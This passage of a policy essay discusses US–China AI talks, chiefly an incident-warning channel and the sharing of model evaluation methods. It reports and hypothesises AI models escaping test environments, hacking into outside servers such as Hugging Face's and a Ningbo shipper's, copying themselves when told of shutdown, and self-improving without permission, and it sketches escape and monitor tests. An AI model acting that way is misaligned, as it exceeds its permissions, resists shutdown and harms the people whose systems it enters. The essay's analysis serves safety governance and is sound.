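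Detailed talks about military systems are no easier, because the panel and the Global Dialogue can't hold them. A nuclear power that won't tell one rival how its warning software works is even less likely to tell the General Assembly. A bilateral channel is clearly better for these subjects if the two governments want to use it. If they don't, a wide forum may be the only place where another country can ask them why.

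## A first step: a channel for warning of AI incidents

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents. It is meant for emergencies, whereas most of what the United States and China have arranged on AI is discussion. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) argued for such a channel about three weeks after the Geneva talks.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the channel as a confidence-building measure. It has no enforcement or verification, but it might stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. US and Chinese experts warned that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave leaders only minutes to decide whether the other government was responsible (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026).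 Among other measures, they proposed a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI (The Jerusalem Post, *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*).

A wrong guess could be disastrous, because the American nuclear policy review of 2022 allows for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks, possibly including cyberattacks (Al-Sayed, 2026, *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*).

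### From detection to response

Very little is public about how the channel works. Bessent has said that either government should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), it was still unclear on 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen summit opened, who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify and what should follow an alert. Bessent's account of the summit, as AsiaOne reported it, doesn't mention the channel.

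The first to notice an incident will usually be the company that runs the model or the organisation whose computers it has entered, since neither government watches every laboratory. Al-Sayed notes that some recent intrusions became known only because companies reported them. In one case, OpenAI disclosed that a model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026. EconoTimes reports that the company found no evidence of access to individual patients' records.

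Some American companies must report incidents, but to state governments, not to the officials who would use the channel. California gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law sets a 72-hour limit for safety incidents, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025). China's national guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and describe how a company should respond. Neither country has explained how a company's report would reach the channel.

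Officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh propose counting only a distinct event in which an AI system endangers life or property and that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The Australian intrusion would probably not meet this high threshold. A low threshold would let in too many minor incidents. Wang cites a British institute that recorded 306 cases of loss of control in July 2026 alone, or about ten a day. If every one went through the channel, the people reading the messages would soon stop treating them as urgent.

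A threshold that depends on harm can also come too late. If thieves steal a model's weights, the developer may know about the theft but never learn what the thieves did with them. Under California's law, such a theft becomes a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, as Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out. They would have three events trigger an international alert before anyone confirms harm:

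- a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- someone steals a model's weights
- a developer loses control of a model

The idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but excluded a case of military targeting because military AI was outside their scope.

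The exclusion matters because one of the most alarming AI errors of 2026 involved the American military. Wang recounts a CNN report that an intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship during the conflict with Iran. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for nuclear weapons, and aircraft had already taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst rejected the finding. CNN relied on four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. If the account is right, warning Beijing would have meant admitting that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a software error, and Washington might well prefer to say nothing. It is also unclear whether the channel covers military AI.

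Neither government has published a format for the messages. Al-Sayed describes a possible model, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. The centers exchange short, formatted messages about arms control around the clock. A similar format for AI might include the time of the incident, the affected systems, whether the AI model is still running and what the recipient can do to protect itself. Officials would then not have to draft and translate a message from scratch in an emergency. Elmgren and Koh would limit messages to technical facts, leaving out intelligence and any judgement about blame.

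The two governments also haven't settled who would receive a message. Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue, but that doesn't establish who would be on duty overnight, and according to Wang, China has not clearly assigned the line to any institution. Writing before the September agreement, Elmgren and Koh suggested the State Department, which already runs the American nuclear centre, with technical help from CAISI. In their proposal, the Chinese counterparts would be the Foreign Ministry and the internet regulator. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because governments often suspend military contacts during a dispute.

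The recipient could acknowledge the message, ask questions, or warn companies at risk. Warning companies may be the most useful response, since the operators of a power station can't act on a warning that stays inside a ministry. OpenAI has called for secure channels that include operators of critical infrastructure as well as governments, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* also proposes that the two countries review each incident together afterwards.

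### A hypothetical case

Suppose a laboratory in California is testing a new model's hacking skills. At two in the morning on a Saturday, the model gets out of the test environment and into the servers of a shipping company in Ningbo, a Chinese port city, where it changes some container schedules. The engineers notice at nine and stop the model. By then the shipping company has found an intruder with American internet addresses and called the authorities.

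The laboratory may have no legal duty to tell the federal government. Nobody's life is in immediate danger, so California's 24-hour rule probably doesn't apply. If the laboratory calls CAISI anyway, the staff will understand the problem but will have to find someone with the authority to warn the Chinese government. Meanwhile, Chinese officials are asking whether the National Security Agency is behind the intrusion.

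Their suspicion would be natural. According to Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, Hugging Face did not know who had broken into its servers in July 2026 until OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. The article also cites the head of one AI nonprofit, who said that people would have called the same act cyberwarfare if a Chinese model had done it.

American officials now have to decide whether to admit fault. The company's lawyers will worry that the shipping company could use an admission in court, and the White House will worry about headlines. Zhang and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for AI companies addresses a similar fear by stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The two governments could put the same statement at the top of every message. It wouldn't bind a Chinese court, but it would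 let officials describe what happened before they settled who should pay.

The next difficulty is that the model got in through a previously unknown flaw in port software that American ports also use. A message describing the flaw would therefore help Chinese intelligence as well as the shipping company. A sensible compromise would be to send the addresses of the affected machines at once, so that the company can disconnect them, and report the flaw to the software's maker, which could then release a patch in both countries at the same time. But until then, other Chinese ports would remain exposed, perhaps for several days, without knowing why.

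The hardest part is showing that the intrusion was not an attack, because an American spy agency caught in the same servers could also claim that a laboratory had made a mistake. A warning is more believable if it arrives before the victim notices the intrusion, but in this case the Americans have already missed that chance.

The Americans could still offer evidence. With their first message they might send a digital fingerprint of each of the laboratory's log files, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the file. If they later let Chinese engineers read some of the files, the codes would show that nobody had changed them since that message, though someone could have falsified them earlier. The files might also reveal how good the model is at hacking. Beijing would have to judge the explanation partly by whether the intrusion stopped and whether the Americans kept answering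 questions.

### Misuse and self-improvement

The choices depend on the cause. They would be different if criminals had used the laboratory's model to break into the same servers, or if the model had never left the laboratory but had begun, without permission, to train a more capable version of itself.

| | Criminals misuse the model | The model malfunctions | The model starts to improve itself |
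|---|---|---|---|
| What the sender admits | its safeguards failed | its developer lost control for a time | its laboratory may be far ahead |
| What the recipient can do | block the attackers and look for them | disconnect and clean the affected machines | very little |
| What the recipient may suspect | the criminals work for the state | the accident was an attack | the sender wants it to slow down |

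Misuse is the easiest kind of incident to report, because both governments can present themselves as victims of the same criminals. Elmgren and Koh include misuse by non-state actors in their proposal but would handle attacks by governments separately. Officials may not know whether a government is behind an attack until long after a warning would have been useful.

The channel is poorly suited to warnings about self-improvement. Nobody in China has suffered damage, so the event would probably fall below Elmgren and Koh's threshold. It might meet Gomez and colleagues' criteria, because the model acted without its developer's permission, but Chinese officials who received the message would have no machines to disconnect. If the new model then copied itself onto a server in Ningbo, they could disconnect that server, and the case would become much like the malfunction.

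### What older lines and agreements show

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) reports that the American paper that led to it was about reducing the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. The line carried written text, which gave each side time to read a message carefully before replying. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that the two governments used it dozens of times. Evidently, bitter rivals can keep a line open if both fear an accidental war.

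It is less certain how much the hotline helped. *Call me maybe*, a study for philanthropists about hotlines, finds little empirical evidence that they work in crises. Nobody can count the wars that a message prevented. The hotline's task was also easier in one respect, because leaders mostly needed it in crises that both already knew about, whereas an AI warning may concern something the other side hasn't noticed.

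The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a closer match. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded that April, the Soviet government kept quiet until detectors in Sweden picked up the radiation two days later. Governments adopted the convention in September. A state must give notice of an accident if radioactive material has crossed, or may cross, a border in amounts that could affect another country's safety. It must report the time, place and nature of the accident and supply information that helps other countries protect themselves. Each state names a contact point available at all hours. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

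Negotiators could use the same threshold for AI, because it depends on an accident's possible effects abroad, regardless of who was at fault. The Ningbo intrusion would clearly meet it, while a model that misbehaved inside a sealed laboratory would not, unless it seemed likely to get out. But radiation reveals a reactor accident even if the government doesn't report it, as happened in 1986, whereas an AI intrusion may never be traced to its source. Reactors are also few and closely regulated, while a company can run a dangerous AI test without any official knowing.

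US–China lines have a worse record. In 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Bill Clinton's call for several days. In 2001, after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided, the Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A call on the defence line also requires 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh.

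Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for the silence. Chinese leaders see crisis lines as "seatbelts for speeders", which make the Americans feel safe enough to keep operating near China's coast. They may also want to use a crisis to show resolve. Junior officials who talk directly to a foreign government risk accusations of foreign influence, so nobody answers until the top leaders have decided what to say.

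The line has worked at least once. In the autumn of 2020, the top American general used it to assure his Chinese counterpart that Trump would not manufacture a crisis before the election. China feared an imminent attack at the time and wanted the information. It may also want a warning about an AI incident, because the shipping company in Ningbo needs to know which machines to disconnect, however angry its government is. But the embassy bombing is a reason for caution, since the Americans were calling about an accident then too.

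A text line would make some of this easier. Freeman and McFarland cite Ruhl's suggestion that the recipient could confirm that a message had arrived without formally replying. A junior official in Beijing could then press a button and pass the message to superiors. A text line would help less if the laboratory were in Shanghai and the damage in Los Angeles, because Chinese officials would have to send the first message, and approval from the top might take days.

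### Regular contact before a crisis

*Before the first AI crisis*, an article by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before an emergency. The Ningbo case shows why this might help. Officials who had exchanged messages every month would already know whom to contact and what the other side meant by words such as "contained". They could also practise with invented incidents and find problems before a real crisis, such as one side having no one on duty at weekends.

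Elmgren and Koh similarly recommend that the two sides keep the channel working through routine exchanges. The channel would then carry both routine messages and urgent alerts. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry group, distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and often informal, from incident reporting, which follows a specific event. Officials would need to clearly separate the two, or an urgent alert might wait in a queue with the monthly updates.

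There is some evidence that the two countries can keep up such a routine. Godek and Elmgren point to the talks on safety at sea that the two militaries have held under a 1998 agreement. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. Freeman and McFarland are less hopeful, because China often suspends routine military contacts when relations worsen. Regular talks about AI could therefore stop just when they were needed. Having civilian agencies run the line with little publicity would reduce that danger, but the September agreement has already made the line a summit achievement, which makes it tempting to suspend.

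### Objections

A warning comes after something has gone wrong, so the channel cannot replace safer tests, but an early warning can still limit the damage. If the model in Ningbo had left copies on other machines, a message at half past nine might have let engineers find them before they spread. Warnings would come sooner if the triggers didn't require proven harm. But software can spread in minutes, and even the European code gives companies two days to report serious damage to critical infrastructure. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) says that an escaped system running in many places would almost certainly cross borders, and its proposed framework doesn't yet cover detection or international coordination.

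A more serious criticism, from Al-Sayed, is that the nuclear centres pass on information about what governments do with their own weapons, whereas private companies run the most advanced AI models. She considers a similar line for AI pointless unless governments also regulate those companies and hold them accountable. A federal duty to report incidents within hours would directly address this and cost far less than a licensing system, though Trump's dislike of regulation makes even that uncertain. Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting inside both countries is underdeveloped but would build the channel anyway, because waiting for better rules could take too long.

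The victim's government could also start the exchange. China could ask Washington whether an intruder in Ningbo came from an American laboratory, and Washington could call the laboratories the same morning. This would work even if the laboratory responsible had kept quiet, provided it answered its own government honestly. But Beijing would have to reveal that it had found the intruder, and it might not want to if it suspected a spy.

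Nothing can force a government to send a warning, though a government caught hiding an incident will lose trust. A clear threshold for which incidents require a warning would leave governments fewer excuses for staying silent. The two sides could also agree to acknowledge every question within a few hours, even if they had no answer yet. Repeated failures to do so would at least be easy to notice.

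False alarms may be mistaken or deliberate. An engineer might misread a log, for example, but such mistakes are manageable if senders say how certain they are and can withdraw a warning later. A government might also send a false alarm deliberately, to make the other side shut down a port or to pass off a real attack as an accident. Recipients can protect themselves by checking their own systems before doing anything disruptive. A government that blamed runaway software too often would soon lose credibility, but that might not deter one that needed to deceive others only once.

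## A first step: comparing definitions and ways of testing models

A warning that a model has escaped control is of little use unless both governments mean the same thing by "escaped" and have engineers who can recognise an escape. Many proposals for US–China talks therefore begin with shared terms and model evaluation, which means testing what a model can do and how it behaves.

Limits on AI would need the same groundwork. Suppose the two governments wanted to ban models that can copy themselves onto outside machines. They would have to decide whether the ban covers a model that copies its weights but can't start the copy, and then find a test they both trusted. Talks about terms and tests are useful even if no ban follows, because each country can apply what it learns to its own models. The two countries don't need similar laws for this, as Daniel Castro argues in a China Daily article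 summarised by ITIF, a Washington think tank, in *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025).

### Five levels of disclosure

A test for self-copying might work like this. Testers build an imitation of a company's computer network and give the model a routine job there. They let it find a message saying that engineers will shut it down in an hour, and they connect a second server that it has no permission to use. They repeat the exercise 200 times and count how often the model copies itself to the second server. Two governments could discuss this test at five levels:

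1. Definitions. They settle, for example, whether a copy counts if it never starts running. Neither side reveals anything about a particular model.
2. Test design. Testers explain how many runs they need, how they keep the model from noticing the test, and how they get it to try its best.
3. Test results. One side tells the other that its model copied itself in 14 of the 200 runs.
4. Test material. One side hands over the imitation network, the exact instructions and the scoring software.
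5. Access to the model. The other side runs its own tests on the model, either by sending it questions or by examining its weights.

Even sharing test designs can help a rival improve its models. A model that fails a dangerous task may be incapable of it, or may just have had poor instructions, so testers look for ways to draw out its best performance, a process called elicitation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved models' performance on many tasks. Some developers now build it into their products.

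Sharing test material carries a similar risk. A developer could use a test of hacking skill to train a model to hack, as RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out. Sharing can also make the test unreliable, because a model trained on the questions will score higher than its ability warrants.

The five levels don't always run from least to most sensitive. In biology, a list of test questions may be more dangerous to share than a score. A laboratory with an unreleased model might rather hand over an old test than reveal a new score.

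### What the main proposals would share

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, proposes starting with tests for extreme risks. The proposal was published the day before Trump met Xi in Beijing. Singer compares such tests to crash tests for cars, except that a model keeps changing after release, as its developer updates it and users discover new abilities. He suggests discussing, among other subjects, how to organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weaknesses.

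Singer wants the two sides to compare test designs but withhold sensitive material, including how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data and the specialist knowledge they feed into models in fields such as biology. He also wants the US government to consult AI developers about what it can safely say, while bearing in mind that the companies have their own interests.

He also thinks China is more ready for this conversation than it was in Geneva. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results were similar to his company's. If laboratories in both countries already get similar results, comparing their methods may reveal less than officials fear, though each side may also learn less.

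MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from government agencies to meet regularly, build a shared understanding of the risks, and tell each other how they test models and keep them inside safe environments. Neither side would adopt a test in return for a concession. Red lines and restrictions on release might come up later, but only after the exchange had restored some trust.

Export controls would stay separate from the talks. China could not ask for chips in return for safer models, and the United States could not use the talks to hold back Chinese AI. That separation will be hard to maintain while Bessent and He Lifeng are responsible for both trade and AI.

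In May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua suggested four subjects, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*: methods of evaluation, exercises on AI risks, common terms and risk frameworks, and communication about incidents. The two countries could hold the exercises jointly or in parallel. In a parallel exercise, each government might work through the same hypothetical accident at home, then compare its decisions with the other's without showing how it reached them. Of Xiao's four subjects, only communication about incidents appears by name in the Washington texts.

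Xiao (2026) added more detail in September in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, proposing a joint technical working group that would meet regularly as models develop. She sees room for agreement on subjects including test methods, the classification of risks, and what developers should do before release. She also wants researchers to be able to meet online or in third countries without worrying that it will make later travel harder. Xiao criticises Beijing too, for not having publicly set out an agenda and so leaving Washington to shape much of it.

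Unofficial talks have already covered terminology and loss of control, according to Xiao's *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), so officials would have earlier work to build on.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would work on safety because its own security required it, whatever the other did, and any binding agreement would be a bonus. Talks would help both countries make their models safer and let each see what the other was doing. Without that information, he argues, leaders will assume the other side is ignoring safety to win.

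Comparing definitions and tests doesn't depend on trust. Suppose a Chinese official says that his country takes the risk of models copying themselves very seriously. An American tester could ask how Chinese testers keep a model from noticing that it is being tested. A detailed answer would suggest that somebody had worked on the problem. Sheehan accepts that understanding a risk doesn't guarantee action.

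Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, also wants each side to see more of what the other is doing, and cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that supports Sheehan's caution. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety test results with any release over the past year. A Chinese expert might therefore describe an excellent test without knowing whether Chinese companies use it.

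Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. The figures are only illustrative, and nobody can measure safety that precisely. If technical details seemed too risky to share, he would share broader approaches to testing instead.

| Level | Who proposes it | Who would probably refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Xiao; MacCarthy and Schonander | neither, unless one side tries to impose its terms |
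| Test design | all four proposals | the United States, for hacking and nuclear weapons |
| Test results | none of the four explicitly | both, for unreleased models |
| Test material | none of the four | both, for hacking and weapons |
| Access to models | some Chinese researchers | both |

Even definitions can be contentious. Cai Cuihong of Fudan has said that China would not accept risk frameworks that the United States defined alone. Existing documents from both countries may offer a more neutral starting point. The Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* looks for common ground in more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents.

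Two documents may use similar words for different purposes. Kimmel warns in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that "controllable" AI can mean AI that is safe for its users, or AI that protects a country's own technology from foreign threats. The two sides would need to compare examples as well as words.

### Where rivals could do research together

Bucknall and colleagues compare testing with three other areas in which rival countries might cooperate on AI safety. Verification methods are ways to check claims about an AI system, and protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research. For each area, they ask whether cooperation could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They rate the risks as follows:

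| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for a rival | Exposure of secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | minimal | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal |
| Infrastructure | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Evaluations | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | minimal to moderate |

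Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and verification methods are less challenging areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. They don't fully rank the four areas or advise governments to avoid the more challenging two. The ratings are their own judgements and cover only risks, so a government can't use them to determine which area would do the most good.

Singer's proposal for a first step is less risky than the paper's rating for evaluations suggests. In the paper, protocols can include a common definition of an incident, a threshold for unacceptable risk, or the steps of a good risk assessment, so definitions and the general parts of test design belong largely under protocols. Evaluations get higher risk ratings because of elicitation, specialist knowledge and joint testing, most of which Singer would leave out.

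Protocols have a political weakness because governments and companies often try to write standards that suit themselves. This is part of Cai's objection to American frameworks.

Bucknall and colleagues discuss research into verification methods, which can start before anyone agrees to inspections, even though checking on a rival is usually the hardest part of an agreement. For example, scientists could develop a way to confirm how much computing power a company used to train a model, and this probably wouldn't make any model more capable. One side might hide a flaw in the method so that it could cheat later. To reduce that danger, the researchers could publish the code and pay people to find flaws.

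RAND also prefers protocols to technical cooperation, but warns that even general safety advice could backfire. American officials once decided not to give Pakistan a technology that prevents unauthorised nuclear launches because they feared Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness. Similarly, an army that trusted its AI more might use it for more dangerous tasks.

### Secret American tests

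Some of the topics that experts consider most promising for talks also have the most secret tests. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former US officials and six people involved in unofficial talks or AI safety to rate twelve topics for importance and for the chance of progress. AI's role in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats had one of the highest combined scores. But the former officials gave only nuclear risk and the use of AI to repair open-source software a better than 50% chance of progress. The sample is tiny and came from Kimmel's contacts and their referrals.

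Trump's June 2026 order, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking skills. They must also set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

A company can ask whether its model qualifies before deciding whether to give the government the voluntary 30 days of access. The government gets this access before the company releases the model to other trusted partners, which the company and the government can choose together. The order does not authorise requiring a licence or any other permission to release a model.

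A company can refuse to give access, but it cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained that the agency decides through a benchmark "you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). In August, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) described a basic difficulty with such reviews: the same models can strengthen cyber defences and make attacks easier.

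An American delegate could hardly show Chinese officials a test that the NSA may withhold even from the company whose model it assesses. According to the Asia Society, the test is kept secret out of concern that a published threshold could reveal sensitive information about American cyber operations. If the Americans said that a model became dangerous once it could break into a particular kind of system, the Chinese might guess which systems the NSA found hard to enter. Bessent leads the talks and his department helps to develop the benchmark, so he may be asked questions that he can answer but isn't allowed to.

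The procedure is public, however, so delegates could compare it with China's system of compulsory registration and testing, including who decides and how long the government has to examine a model. The order's secret benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so its secrecy doesn't prevent American testers from discussing loss of control.

Tests of AI models' nuclear knowledge are secret partly because the correct answers could help someone build a weapon. The National Nuclear Security Administration and Anthropic have also developed classifiers, programs that can recognise dangerous nuclear questions, which are easier to share than the tests. The Asia Society reports that other developers are learning the method through the Frontier Model Forum. American and Chinese officials might compare ways of building such filters while keeping their test questions secret, though they would also have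 to leave out details that could help someone get past a filter.

### An agency and a network

The two countries also lack matching institutions for such an exchange. CAISI is a US government agency with its own testers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's self-described counterpart to such bodies is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. But the association is a network that leaves testing to its members.

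If CAISI wanted to compare methods of testing for self-copying, the Shanghai AI Laboratory would be a natural partner. It has its own tests and published a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI in July 2025. But it could describe only its own work. Other members might test differently, and the internet regulator might use yet another method in its security assessments. CAISI could therefore need several meetings to learn how China tests for self-copying, while its Chinese visitors could learn about the American methods in one.

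CAISI is not an ideal partner either. It has been involved in American assessments of Chinese models, which the Asia Society describes as sometimes politicised. A Chinese laboratory might reasonably worry that any weakness it disclosed to CAISI would appear in the next assessment.

RAND doesn't consider the lack of a single Chinese agency a serious obstacle, because several Chinese institutions do similar work and some of their senior staff support international cooperation. This argument is convincing for occasional exchanges, but a regular official exchange would be easier if Beijing chose one or two members to take part. The Asia Society thinks the talks themselves might push Beijing to do so. The chosen laboratories would have the expertise but still no power over releases.

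### Are tests for loss of control easier to share?

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) divides the dangerous capabilities that testers look for into two kinds. Offensive capabilities, such as knowledge of how to build a biological weapon, help people do harm. Evasive capabilities help a model escape human oversight, for example by copying itself onto a server outside its developer's control.

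Testers often have to bring out a capability to measure it, so a country that shares a test for an offensive capability may teach its rival how to acquire that capability. Guest and Williams find it harder to imagine how a rival could turn a model's ability to escape oversight into a weapon. They therefore consider even the technical details of tests for this ability suitable for unofficial talks, though they see some risk in sharing them. The same reasoning applies to official talks.

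The hack of Hugging Face weakens their distinction, because OpenAI's models got out of the test environment by hacking. A realistic test of escape may therefore also test hacking. If an American tester explained how a model got into a well-protected server, Chinese officials would learn about an offensive skill.

Testers can leave a server's password where the model will find it, which partly separates the model's willingness to break in from its ability to hack. The test then measures whether the model will use a password without permission, and the testers can describe it without revealing much about hacking. But they won't learn whether the model could have got in without the password.

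Evasion tests can reveal capability in other ways. Guest and Williams note that methods for testing whether a model can copy itself and survive without help may also be useful to anyone building AI agents. Some advice is relevant only to models above a certain level of capability. If a Chinese tester asked how to stop a model from cheating during a week-long task, the Americans might conclude that China had a model capable of working for a week. News that a laboratory has begun testing for a danger may also suggest that its models are close to posing it.

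Bucknall and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to test the systems that monitor and control a model. They think this is less risky than cooperating on tests of the model itself. Delegates could compare ways of planting a forbidden action and checking whether a monitor notices it. They would probably not disclose which actions their own monitors missed, because a spy could use that information.

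Tests of automated AI research are harder to share, because both countries want research skill more than any other capability. But each country could run a test like TasteVal at home, and the two governments could agree on what score should worry them without revealing how close their own laboratories are to it.

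## Do narrow first steps lead to larger ones?

Supporters of modest AI talks often defend them on the grounds that they may lead to larger agreements. Neither a line for reporting incidents nor a meeting about test methods limits what companies can build. But supporters hope that governments which keep small agreements will find it easier to reach larger ones, perhaps including such limits.

### How a small step might help

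A narrow first step could make a larger agreement quicker to draft. Suppose officials in Washington and Beijing exchange messages about AI incidents every month for two years. By then, each side would know whom to call and how long the other's superiors take to answer. Both ministries would have staff who understand the subject and agree on what "escape" means. They would also have a record of replies, showing, for example, that one side answered 18 of the other's 20 questions on time. If their presidents then wanted an agreement on testing models before release, these officials could draft it much faster than officials who had never worked together.

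Narrow first steps can lead to larger ones only if the officials involved stay in their posts or at least train their successors. Each side must also be able to check whether the other keeps its promises. It can check whether a message gets an answer, but not whether the other country keeps humans in control of its nuclear weapons. So even if both sides observe the Lima statement, it gives them little evidence that the other keeps its promises. Both governments must want the larger agreement for reasons of their own, because they might just as easily learn from regular contact that they disagree. There must also be enough time to reach that agreement before the danger arrives.

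### The case for building trust first

MacCarthy and Schonander want governments to build trust before they discuss red lines. A government that suspects a trap will probably refuse limits if they are proposed first, and it may refuse harmless exchanges too.

But MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the exchange could grow into a non-regulatory network of specialised officials from many countries, rather than a treaty. One of their models is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments launched in November 2024 without China. For them, a larger step means more participants and better methods.

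Talking may not be enough to create trust. In NewsTimes' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026), Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who has taken part in many unofficial discussions, said that Chinese security and defence scholars were especially suspicious of the Americans. They pointed to Trump's loosening of AI rules at home as proof that safety talks were a trap. The United States might answer that objection by regulating its own companies, but not by holding friendly meetings.

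Some former American officials support the talks even if they lead to nothing further. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, values them for what they reveal about China's progress, including vulnerabilities that Washington might exploit. That possibility is a good reason for Washington to attend, but it is just as good a reason for Chinese delegates to say little.

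Chris McGuire would combine talks with tighter export controls. He led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and earlier worked on arms control with Russia, according to the biography printed with his *How Trump should approach AI talks with China*. He wants safety agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI, and he evidently doesn't think trust has to come first.

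### Talk, but sign nothing

In *AI Dialogue with China*, published the week before the May 2026 summit, the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, welcomes regular talks, voluntary norms and ways to manage a crisis. It worries that talks will drift into binding limits that hold back only the side that honours them, so it too believes that small steps can lead to larger ones.

R Street gives two historical examples. The first is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the tonnage of their battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without limits. By then, R Street argues, the other four had planned their navies around the treaty's restrictions. The second is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and immediately began a huge secret weapons programme, and South Africa and Iraq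 also cheated.

R Street blames both failures on how hard it was to verify compliance and how easy it was to cheat. It considers AI even harder to check, because there is "no equivalent of naval tonnage" and a research programme that complied with a treaty would look the same as one that violated it.

This explanation doesn't fit the naval treaty well. Battleships are easy to count, which is why R Street uses tonnage as its standard. Japan also announced its withdrawal openly, and the treaty required two years' notice, so the limits ran until the end of 1936. They ended because Japan was no longer willing to stay, and no inspection could have changed that. For years, Congress also held back the American navy by funding fewer ships than the naval treaties allowed.

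The Biological Weapons Convention is a better example, because the Soviet programme was secret. But the convention has no inspection system, so it shows what can happen when nobody checks whether countries obey a ban. The United States had also renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty, so the treaty didn't require it to give up a programme it would otherwise have kept.

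Both treaties limited weapons from the start. R Street points out that they began with talks, but every agreement does. They are evidence about the dangers of a bad treaty, but provide little evidence about whether an incident line would turn into one.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, makes a broader objection. It sees AI as a general-purpose capability and argues that applying the "count-and-cap" methods of arms control to it is a category error. It says the real competition is over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. But computing power comes from physical chips, which inspectors can count.

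### What inspectors could count

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to tonnage, since training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the inspectors' job into three parts: watching known chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and finding hidden ones. They think inspectors could manage the known chips, because inspectors can cut the power to a building as a last resort. New chips are manageable too, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones.

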